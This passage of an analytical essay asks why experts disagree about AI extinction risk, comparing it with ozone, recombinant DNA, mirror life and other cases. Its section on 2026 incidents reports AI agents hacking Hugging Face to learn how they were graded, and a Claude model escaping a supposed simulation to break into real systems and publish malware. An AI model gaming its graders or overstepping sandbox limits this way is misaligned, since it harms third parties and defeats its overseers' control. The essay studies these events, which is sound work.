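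Hinton's estimates show how much a person's answer can depend on what other experts think. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives his estimate of the chance of extinction as 10% to 20%. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that his independent assessment is above 50%. He seems to give the lower figure to allow for colleagues who see less danger. If many experts adjust their answers like this, surveys will show more agreement than if everyone judged alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20% in 2023. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that has no goals of its own, so he accepts that a tool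 would be safer than an agent but doubts that companies will stop at tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction estimates as a basis for policy because they think nobody can calculate them reliably. They prefer measures that make society more resilient whatever AI turns out to do, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers because this would concentrate power. A government could adopt some of their proposals without deciding who is right about superintelligence, but banning superintelligence would go against their advice to avoid drastic restrictions.

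Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such deep disagreement is a sign of an immature field, and that it should worry people when that field is building ever more powerful machines. They are right that disagreement isn't reassuring, but as they acknowledge, it isn't evidence of catastrophe either. Estimates of ozone loss varied by a factor of about five even though the danger was real, and biologists were just as uncertain about recombinant DNA, which turned out to be mostly safe.

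In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. They saw a real risk that AI capabilities would advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Someone could sign this request for the means to slow down without thinking it was time to use them. The signatories are hard to accuse of misunderstanding the technology, though they are a self-selected part of the companies' staff.

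### Two bodies that look for common ground

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in 2023. Bengio chairs it, and 96 experts worked on the first full edition, published in early 2025. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. Bommasani considers it the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy, but points out that it is mainly meant to report what experts think, including where they already agree, and was not designed to bring them closer together.

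The 2025 edition recorded broad agreement that the AI systems of the time were not capable enough to cause loss of control. LeCun and Yampolskiy also agree about present systems. The contributors disagreed about the years ahead. Some considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The February 2026 edition again concluded that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but noted that they were improving in relevant ways, such as working without supervision. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably made it easier for so many countries to take part.

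The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its design borrows from the IPCC, and its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. That autumn, Bommasani thought the panel's function was still unclear and that American opposition might endanger it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites the panel's later brief on AI agents, misalignment and the risk of losing human control, which draws on one of the 2026 security incidents. An incident gives the panel something more definite to assess than a probability, but a contained incident can't show how likely an uncontained one is.

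### Has opinion moved in 2026?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

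Some insiders gave much higher estimates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's minimum of 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, and Williams's 70% in three years is about 33% a year. People working on the same problem at rival companies can therefore all sound alarmed in a headline even though their estimates of annual risk differ by a factor of about 30.

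Many of these estimates predate 2026. Hinton and Bengio had been giving estimates of 10% or more for years, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% in 2025. In 2026, some insiders began to expect the danger sooner and to discuss slowing down more openly. Amodei called for slowing the race in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman supported the call. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the alarm came from a series of incidents and the researchers' warnings, but competition between the companies could still make a slowdown unlikely.

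Polls from the same months also suggest growing support for restraint. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reported that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to pursue global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute supported that survey, and few respondents were likely to be AI researchers. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

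That majority concerns how to respond, so it can't be compared directly with the 2023 median, which put the chance of extinction at 5%. A researcher who still accepts that figure could reasonably want to slow down, and so could one who worries only about jobs or cyberattacks. Finding out whether researchers' estimates have risen would require asking a similar group the 2023 question in the same words.

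## Do money and the cost of restraint decide who agrees?

Far more money depends on AI than on any of the other five technologies, which may keep AI experts from agreeing. The hypothesis is that the more money people would lose if a technology were restrained, the less experts will agree that its danger is real. Money could have this effect in three ways.

1. It could change what experts believe. Researchers whose salaries or grants depend on a technology may find the case against it weaker than other people do.
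2. It could change which experts the public hears. A company can pay for advertisements, reports and speaking tours until a few doubters seem like half the field.
3. It could change whether agreement leads to action. Companies can lobby against limits that nearly all the experts support.

Companies can publicise doubters, which makes a dispute look bigger than it is, and can lobby to delay a response that experts may already favour. Neither reduces agreement among experts unless it changes what they believe. Evidence that companies did these things therefore doesn't show that money and the cost of restraint decide who agrees.

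### DuPont changes sides

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of the American capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont responded to Molina and Rowland's warning by asking Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science. It joined other producers in giving $3 million to $5 million to academic researchers, and estimated that industries connected with CFCs added more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

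In June 1975 DuPont advertised in *The New York Times* that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. About two weeks later a trade magazine quoted its chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish", according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company.

DuPont lost the argument over CFC propellants in spray cans. Johnson Wax and other consumer companies gave them up before the government banned them, which left American CFC producers with too many factories and unable to raise their prices in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont's chemists had found possible replacements by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete. The company stopped paying for that research in the early 1980s, when forecasts of ozone loss were falling and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules.

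DuPont changed its position in September 1986. Until then it had treated scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait. Now it argued that scientists might need decades to work out a safe rate of growth for CFCs, and that it would be prudent to limit emissions worldwide in the meantime. It still saw no immediate danger at current levels. It also said that there had been no market or regulatory incentive to develop substitutes, and that with the right incentives they could be on sale in about five years.

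DuPont later supported the Montreal Protocol. In March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, and three weeks later the company reversed that decision, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*.

### Profit and manufactured doubt

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported limits on CFCs largely because it expected to gain from them, and they call this kind of alliance between environmentalists and companies "the green and the greedy". The two main CFCs no longer earned much. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, so it could take in the same revenue with at most a fifth of the volume. Only a few large firms had the skill to make the substitutes. But customers would not pay more while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs before it could sell the substitutes. It also wanted rules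 that bound its European rivals.

DuPont has always given a different reason, and in later testimony it attributed the 1988 decision to the scientific consensus in the Ozone Trends Panel's report. The timing supports this, since the report came out between DuPont's refusal and its reversal. The profits were also uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that month that the main substitutes were at least five years away, and that a promising replacement for a CFC solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Electronics firms later switched to cleaning methods that didn't need DuPont's chemicals at all, and Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs. The commercial account therefore better explains why DuPont could afford to accept the panel's findings than why it did so that month.

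*Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) covers the same years but focuses on the physicist S. Fred Singer rather than DuPont. In April 1987, Singer wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the missing ozone might only have moved somewhere else. In 1989 he accused scientists of wanting prestige and grants, and claimed that substitutes for CFCs would certainly work less well. In September 1995 he told Congress that there was "no scientific consensus on ozone depletion or its consequences". A few weeks later, Molina, Rowland and Crutzen won the Nobel Prize for their work on ozone. Oreskes and Conway connect the campaign to think tanks that opposed regulation and took money from businessmen, corporations and conservative foundations. In the 1970s, the aerosol industry had paid a British professor to tour the United States attacking the research, according to the LitCharts study guide to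 the book.

The two accounts mostly fit together. Maxwell and Briscoe explain how a company's interests helped turn a warning into a treaty, and Oreskes and Conway explain why newspapers and politicians kept hearing that the science was in doubt. Singer published most of these attacks after DuPont had backed limits, so he can't simply have been defending its sales. More importantly, Oreskes and Conway write that almost nobody who did research on stratospheric ozone shared his theory. The campaign confused the public debate while researchers kept moving towards agreement.

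Singer's accusation about grants is a version of the money hypothesis. Oreskes and Conway answer that scientists who wanted more funding would have kept asking for more research, and would not have announced that they knew enough to justify rules. That is only half convincing, because a frightening problem can attract more money than an unsolved one. A better answer is that two scientists employed by DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, reached much the same conclusion as everyone else. In June 1986, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland modelled the effect of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. However, CFCs were no longer very profitable by then.

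Members of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and refrigeration engineers, resisted controls on CFCs for more than a decade and stayed sceptical even after DuPont changed its position. According to a summary of the historical study *Dynamics of Doubt*, the society presented environmental concerns as an attack on engineering and on American technological dominance. Its members seem to have been defending their profession more than anyone's revenue.

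### How much money is in AI, and what its researchers think

In 1988 the CFC market that DuPont dominated was worth $2.7 billion a year, or between $7 billion and $8 billion in today's money. Anthropic alone took in about $17 billion between July and September 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect for the year at as much as $828 billion. Some of that would happen without AI, but AI is the main reason the total is so large.

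AI also lacks the conditions that helped with CFCs. CFCs made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, so a more expensive substitute barely changed the price. A company that had to stop developing its most advanced AI would have no obvious substitute to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate policy would lack these advantages too.

Companies also do most frontier AI development. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which companies made 87 on their own and universities made one. Universities may well contribute more through papers and ideas, which this count doesn't include. But developers released 80 of the 95 models without training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what companies say about them.

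If money shaped what AI researchers believe about the danger, those in industry should give lower odds of catastrophe than those in universities. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, both groups gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, according to an appendix to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Both also gave a median 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level AI, though industry researchers gave a slightly higher chance of an "extremely good" one (12.75%, compared with 10% among academics). Answers differed more by how much people had thought about the question than by where they worked. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%, and those who had thought about it little gave 5%.

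The matching medians for academic and industry researchers are evidence against the idea that employers determine beliefs, but they are not decisive. Many academics take industry grants or hope for industry jobs, so the two groups' interests may differ less than their employers do. Researchers at the few leading companies, who have the most to lose, are probably only a small part of the industry group. And when so many people answer in round numbers, two medians can easily match even if the groups' views differ.

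Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the UCL survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 25% of industry researchers thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public, and academics sided with the public. The gap between industry researchers and the public is small, even though a rule about training data would directly affect companies' costs.

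### Do AI companies gain from talk of extinction?

Some critics reverse the hypothesis and argue that AI companies profit from warnings of catastrophe. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the American cigarette companies whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have found a better method in talking about the end of civilisation, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the people who build such powerful systems can control them.

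The evidence comes from events in 2023. Elon Musk and some other executives joined the call for a pause in March, but none of them paused. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Within months, by Kayser-Bril's account, she was pushing to weaken the European Union's AI Act. These events are consistent with a strategy but don't establish one, and Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed the message working than that they planned it. They may also have failed to pause because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals.

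Defenders of the companies can reply that the warnings harm the companies' own interests. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that its public positions on AI safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). In the same document, it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A prospectus is a poor guide to sincerity, because listing a risk helps protect a company if shareholders later sue, and some investors may read the danger as a sign of how powerful the product is. But the political risks look real enough, and a company that only wanted to look powerful could have avoided them.

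Some people also don't fit the theory. Turing gave his warning before there was an AI industry. Bengio runs a non-profit, while LeCun, the best-known sceptic, spent years at Meta. Money from outside the companies can also look suspicious to people who distrust the warnings. Scientific American noted that AI Impacts had received funding from Effective Altruism Funds, which led some researchers to suspect that the effective altruism movement had influenced AI Impacts's questions about extinction.

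If money can explain both why companies deny a danger and why they advertise it, it can explain almost anything they do. DuPont's history suggests that a company's motives are also weak evidence about whether a danger is real. The company probably expected to gain from limits on CFCs, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer.

Whether a restraint also binds competitors helps explain who will accept it. The AI company employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement had more to lose from a slowdown than almost any other experts, which counts against the hypothesis that financial interest decides who agrees. But they were asking for the means to slow everyone down together, which would cost their employers much less than stopping alone. Similarly, DuPont backed the Montreal Protocol once American officials could assure it that European producers would gain no advantage.

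### Disputes without much money

Commercial revenue does not easily explain why experts disagree about gain-of-function research and solar geoengineering. Governments have paid for most of the disputed virus experiments, and the companies selling geoengineering are tiny.

The hypothesis does better if "stakes" includes careers and grants. A ban on enhancing flu viruses would barely affect a national economy, but a virologist who has spent twenty years learning how they spread between ferrets could lose a laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby suggest that the same grants could pay for safer work, which would cost a funding agency nothing but may badly damage that virologist's career. In geoengineering, the seven scientists who wrote the 2023 call for balanced research declared an interest in its funding. Most climate scientists oppose using the technology, and few of them would lose anything if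 it were abandoned, but they disagree about whether to study it.

Career interests don't always favour the technology, however. Some climate scientists have avoided research on geoengineering to protect their reputations. Cohen and Boyer acted against their obvious interests when they signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, which restricted the method they had just invented. Wright's argument that politics and commerce later helped to produce the reassurance may be partly right, but it can't explain why the people with most to gain had asked for a halt.

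Mirror life is the best case for seeing how the cost of a restriction affects agreement, because the same experts have considered a cheap restriction and an expensive one. James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund argues that mirror life is easier to prevent than dangerous AI because hardly anyone would profit from making it. Zhu replies that restrictions on related research would be expensive. Dozens of mirror-image molecules are already candidate drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases, and Zhu hopes for mirror enzymes that break down plastic and sensors that detect illness. Experts largely agree to give up mirror organisms, but they disagree about the mirror ribosome, which might speed up drug discovery and which Zhu's own group is trying to build.

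We would expect that if cost mattered, but cost isn't the only difference. A ribosome can't reproduce or infect anyone, so biologists would have reason to treat it more leniently even if it were worthless. A personal stake also doesn't seem to determine what people believe about the danger. Adamala once had a grant to work towards a mirror cell but now wants to stop at the ribosome, which is where Zhu thinks the losses would begin.

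## Does a clear mechanism or visible harm bring agreement?

Immunologists and microbiologists found the danger of a mirror organism believable partly because they could check the argument. Hardly anyone stood to profit from such an organism, but that doesn't explain their judgment. In a discussion of mirror life on the newsletter Roots of Progress, one reader found the *Science* article refreshing compared with writing on extinction from AI, because it was grounded in "mechanistic understanding and real-world knowledge".

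A mechanism is clear to the extent that an established science can check each step between the technology and the harm without causing the catastrophe. Clarity should be judged for each step rather than for a whole field. The newsletter's author ranked fields by how well people understand them, with asteroid orbits at the top, biology and climate in the middle, and AI at the bottom. A reader who had worked in chiral chemistry objected, fairly, that a hypothesis can stray far from known science even in a well-understood field. In the mirror-life warning, for example, the claim that mirror bacteria would resist phages is close to textbook biology, but the claim that they would spread worldwide is not.

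### Why clear steps need not fix the odds

Two experts can agree on the list of steps in an argument and still reach very different conclusions, because small differences in the probability they give each step multiply. In the five-step argument about AI, an expert who puts every step at 90% gets a total of about 59%, while one who puts every step at 50% gets about 3%. A 1.8-fold difference at each step becomes a difference of about 19-fold in the total.

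Checking a step narrows this gap only if it pushes the probability close to 0 or 1. If experiments put four of the steps at 99%, and experts still disagree over whether the fifth is 50% or 90% likely, their estimates for the whole sequence are 48% and 86%. But scientists can often show that a step is possible without showing how often it happens. The ferret experiments showed that bird flu can become transmissible between mammals, but not how often a laboratory worker would catch it.

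### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a precise estimate is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound, as Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to Fouchier. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. A risk assessment supplies only that number, because its authors can't allow for mistakes they don't know they have made. In their worked example:

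1. An assessment puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion.
2. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only one chance in a thousand of containing a serious flaw.
3. The reader thinks a catastrophe unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and puts that chance at one in a thousand too.
4. The sound-argument term comes to just under one in a billion, and the flawed-argument term to one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure.

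A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct rather than error, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk assessment among the background theory, the model built from it and the calculations. It suggests that one mistake in a thousand is a reasonable rate for simple calculations, based on errors in hospital drug doses. At that rate, an assessment with fifty such calculations would have about a 5% chance of at least one mistake. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere correctly concluded that a bomb wouldn't do so. But according to the Roots of Progress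 discussion, they got a related calculation wrong, and a later bomb test was larger than expected and killed bystanders.

When a risk estimate is already close to zero, nearly any alternative is higher, although Ord and colleagues accept that in general a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. By the same reasoning, allowing for a flaw lowers estimates close to 100%. For example, if there were a 20% chance that Yampolskiy's argument for a 99% risk from AI is flawed, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is, the combined risk would be about 81%.

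The formula is less helpful for finding the true risk, because someone has to guess the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. With the two guesses from the worked example, the formula still gives a risk of about one in a million. Changing the guessed chance of catastrophe if the argument fails from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the result to about one in a billion. The 10⁻⁴⁰ makes no practical difference to either result. The formula gives a good reason to distrust a tiny estimate, but two people who accept it can still disagree about the risk by a factor of a thousand.

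A second, independent argument helps more. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The polyoma tests provided somewhat similar support, because the mice stayed free of infection whether or not biologists were right about why.

### The test applied to the six cases

| Case | What established science could check | What it could not check |
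|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | CFCs reach the stratosphere, sunlight frees their chlorine, and chlorine destroys ozone | Whether the list of reactions was complete |
| Recombinant DNA | Whether altered *E. coli* can survive in the gut, cause disease and spread | Every possible transfer of genes to hardier bacteria |
| Mirror organisms | Phages can't reproduce in them, mirror proteins resist cutting, and some food has no handedness | Whether a whole mirror cell would evade immune systems and thrive in the wild |
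| Gain-of-function research | A flu virus can gain the ability to spread between mammals, and laboratory workers sometimes become infected | How often a careful laboratory would start an outbreak |
| Solar geoengineering | Particles cool the surface and destroy some ozone, and stopping brings rapid warming | Whether governments would fight over it or suddenly stop |
| Artificial intelligence | How present systems behave in tests | Whether far more capable systems would pursue the wrong goals and defeat attempts to stop them |

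The ozone warning does best on this test, yet it did not include the reactions behind the Antarctic hole. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the theory of chemical reactions was adequate, but the model left out the surfaces of icy clouds, where those reactions occur. Chemists' agreement on every listed step did not show that the list was complete. Leaving out the cloud reactions made forecasts of ozone loss too low, but omitting a reaction can also make them too high, as leaving out chlorine nitrate did in 1974.

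In gain-of-function research, a clear mechanism has brought agreement on the danger but almost none on its likelihood. Nearly everyone accepts the same short path to harm. Axios' *The two-sided risks of lab-enhanced viruses* (2021) describes it as the creation of a more dangerous virus followed by a safety failure that lets it out, and notes that some experts think critics overestimate the chance of such a failure. The rival estimates of 2014 and 2015 were based on this same path but differed by a factor of about 40 million.

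A clear account of the steps to a catastrophe can also reassure people. Once specialists had set out what a gut bacterium needs to start an epidemic, they agreed that K-12 lacked it. With geoengineering, the steps that remain unclear are mostly political.

The mechanism is least clear for AI, since several premises of the argument concern systems that nobody has built. Prominent experts also reject the AI danger itself more often than they reject the danger of bird flu or stratospheric particles. We would expect this if clarity mattered, but the disagreement could also arise because far more money depends on AI.

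### Could biologists see the danger before they read about it?

The mirror-life argument looks clear on paper, but it may not have been clear to anyone before somebody wrote it down. Kevin Esvelt was unusually able to test this because he knew the technical report's conclusions before the public did. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), he mainly wanted to know whether AI models could reveal new threats, including biological ones. As part of that study, he asked twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the report, to predict what would happen if someone released mirror *E. coli*.

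They had one hour. Ten of them, chosen at random, could use Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 AI model, and web search, while the other two had only web search. Esvelt also questioned Sonnet and a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, himself, trying not to give away the answers. Copies of Sonnet then marked every response against a list of points from the technical report.

| Who or what produced the answer | Score out of 100 |
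|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Sonnet and web search | 28.5 on average |
| Two biologists with web search only | 43.5 on average |
| A 2010 magazine article on mirror bacteria | 36 |
| Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |
| Haiku, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

Most of the biologists recognised that predators would have trouble with mirror bacteria. But Sonnet often gave them the mistaken answer that the bacteria would starve because most nutrients have the wrong handedness, and they tended to believe it. They also overlooked that slow-growing bacteria can still spread if few of them die. Esvelt got much better answers from the same model by asking for examples and prompting it to reconsider.

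One group had only two people, so the study can't show whether Sonnet helped or hindered. Nor does it cleanly test what biologists can work out alone, because ten of the twelve had a tool that often misled them. Esvelt had helped write the technical report and couldn't rule out hints in his questions. More seriously, the marking treated the report as correct, so a biologist who predicted that mirror bacteria would compete poorly lost marks, although Ellington still thinks they would. The low scores show that the participants didn't reach the report's conclusions in an hour, not that they were wrong.

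Still, the result fits the experience of the people who issued the warning, most of whom had doubted it at first. Specialists already knew many of the separate facts, but nobody had put the microbiology, immunology and ecology in order and worked out what followed from them.

The clarity of a mechanism therefore comes partly from the work people do on a warning, which makes it harder to treat as a cause of agreement. Esvelt, Relman and others were persuading colleagues during the same years they spent making the argument clear. An unclear warning may only need someone to do the same work. That explanation is less convincing for the AI argument, because many people have been trying to clarify it for decades and what it lacks is mostly facts about future systems.

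### Harm that people can see

An early accident might persuade experts who can't check a step in the mechanism any other way. The Antarctic ozone hole is an example, although observing it did not settle its cause until research flights in 1987 provided the evidence.

Covid-19 was far more visible but had the opposite effect on the gain-of-function dispute. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* puts the pandemic's toll at between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), the debate over enhancing viruses has become more bitter since the pandemic began. Because the origin of the virus was unresolved, each side could interpret the pandemic in line with what it already believed.

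The AI incidents of 2026 lie between these two cases. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and reported a fourth incident in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

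In all four Anthropic incidents, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise that its instructions described as a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had left the exercise connected to the internet, and the model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In July the company called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet they could reach was simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

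Anthropic changed its mind after experiments. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software in a public code library. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it was given. Stronger signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue, and had been reckless.

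Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between agents in these four cases and no goal beyond the assigned task. It now thought the known kinds of misalignment could do more damage than it had supposed, but it did not think it had found a new kind. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, including what it would mean for a model to hold a belief. METR also agreed to investigate, and its independence matters because Anthropic was assessing its own products.

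Outside experts disagreed more sharply. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety-testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack was clear evidence that society doesn't yet know how to build such agents fully safely. The security experts in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) thought that familiar security measures could largely control the risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stressed that Anthropic's incidents were not caused by a model deciding to break out.

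These readings are less opposed than they sound. Proper isolation would have prevented the Anthropic incidents, as the company accepts. The incidents also wouldn't have happened if the models had stopped when they first had good evidence that a target was real. When an accident requires two failures, people can't tell from it which one they should worry about more. The blogger Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, similarly says that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can take a near miss as proof of danger or as proof that nothing terrible happened.

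Some views did change. Kapoor and Narayanan still see the incidents as mainly a security problem, and as support for their expectation that rogue behaviour will become obvious while agents are still far from causing serious harm. But they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during testing and underestimated how quickly hacking abilities could improve. They now agree with the safety community that governments and companies urgently need to prevent such incidents, though they would spend additional money on controlling agents before trying to align them.

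The incidents therefore brought some experts closer to agreement on how to respond, but not on how likely a catastrophe was. Members of Congress also proposed new rules that summer, including a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* welcomed the proposals but cautioned that it might be too soon to credit the attack for them.

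### Shared experiments, or proof that comes too late

Experiments may bring experts closer to agreement if arguments fail to and accidents are ambiguous. A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues for experiments. Its author, who worries a great deal about AI, calls the arguments about superintelligence speculative and accepts that society should treat them differently from established findings. The author thinks people will never agree on their starting assumptions, but can agree on facts when the evidence is strong enough to outweigh those assumptions. They can then build arguments on the shared facts and see whose predictions come true.

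Mirror life is a partial counterexample, since researchers in that field reached wide agreement mostly by assembling existing knowledge. But they could draw on a great deal of settled biology, and AI researchers have no comparable body of knowledge about future systems.

Experiments can already check parts of the AI argument. Anthropic built a harmless imitation of the Hugging Face attack and ran eight of its ordinary models through it. None attacked, but a variant that researchers had trained to be more willing to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. This is evidence for one disputed step in the argument, that flawed training can produce harmful behaviour nobody asked for. Sceptics and worriers could both try to repeat the experiment. Anthropic also published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could test the company's interpretation.

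Such experiments must be simulated to be safe, but a capable model may notice the simulation. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic could not tell how they would behave in the real world. Biologists face a similar limit with mirror bacteria.

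Real accidents avoid this problem. One commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* compares them to plane crashes, which are useful more because they give engineers detailed failures to study than because they frighten politicians. *Preparing for a warning shot* also suggests that early safety writers assumed too quickly that no lesser failures would come before a catastrophic one. The summer of 2026 supports both points. But a plane crash leaves most people unharmed and able to learn from it, whereas nobody could use the lesson if a system permanently escaped human control.

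Lesser disasters may not bring an adequate response either. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, cites the world's poor preparation for another pandemic after Covid-19 as evidence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that a useful warning has to arrive in time, surprise people, be blamed on AI and make people want restraint. A large cyberattack might instead persuade governments to buy more AI for defence. Playing down the value of waiting helps the essay's case for an immediate halt to advancing general AI, but the objection doesn't depend on supporting a halt. The objection is also mostly about politicians and the public, and experts could learn a lot from an event that changed no laws.

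The harder problem with relying on experiments is time. The blog Planned Obsolescence points out that Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a consensus formed. AI changes much faster than that. A trial by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. When researchers tried to study tools from late 2025, the design failed because participants dropped out or changed their tasks rather than risk working without AI. Planned Obsolescence argues that this pace could get people killed before scientists agree, but that it also produces evidence so quickly that agreement might still come in time.

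## Does it matter whether the judges are insiders or uninvolved experts?

Most people can't check a warning about a technology for themselves, so they have to decide whose judgement to trust. Some people think those who work on a technology judge its dangers best, because they know the details and outsiders often worry about things that specialists ruled out long ago. Others think insiders can all miss the same danger, because they share teachers, funders and a wish to continue the work. Outsiders are freer to object but may not understand the technology.

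The earlier cases support both views. Fred Singer, a physicist from outside ozone research, was wrong about ozone. The molecular biologists at Asilomar knew more than anyone about joining DNA, but it took specialists in gut infections, who were outsiders to the technique, to explain what a bacterium needs to start an epidemic. It therefore makes more sense to ask who has expertise in each step of an argument than who is an insider to the whole field.

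### How many opinions is a crowd worth?

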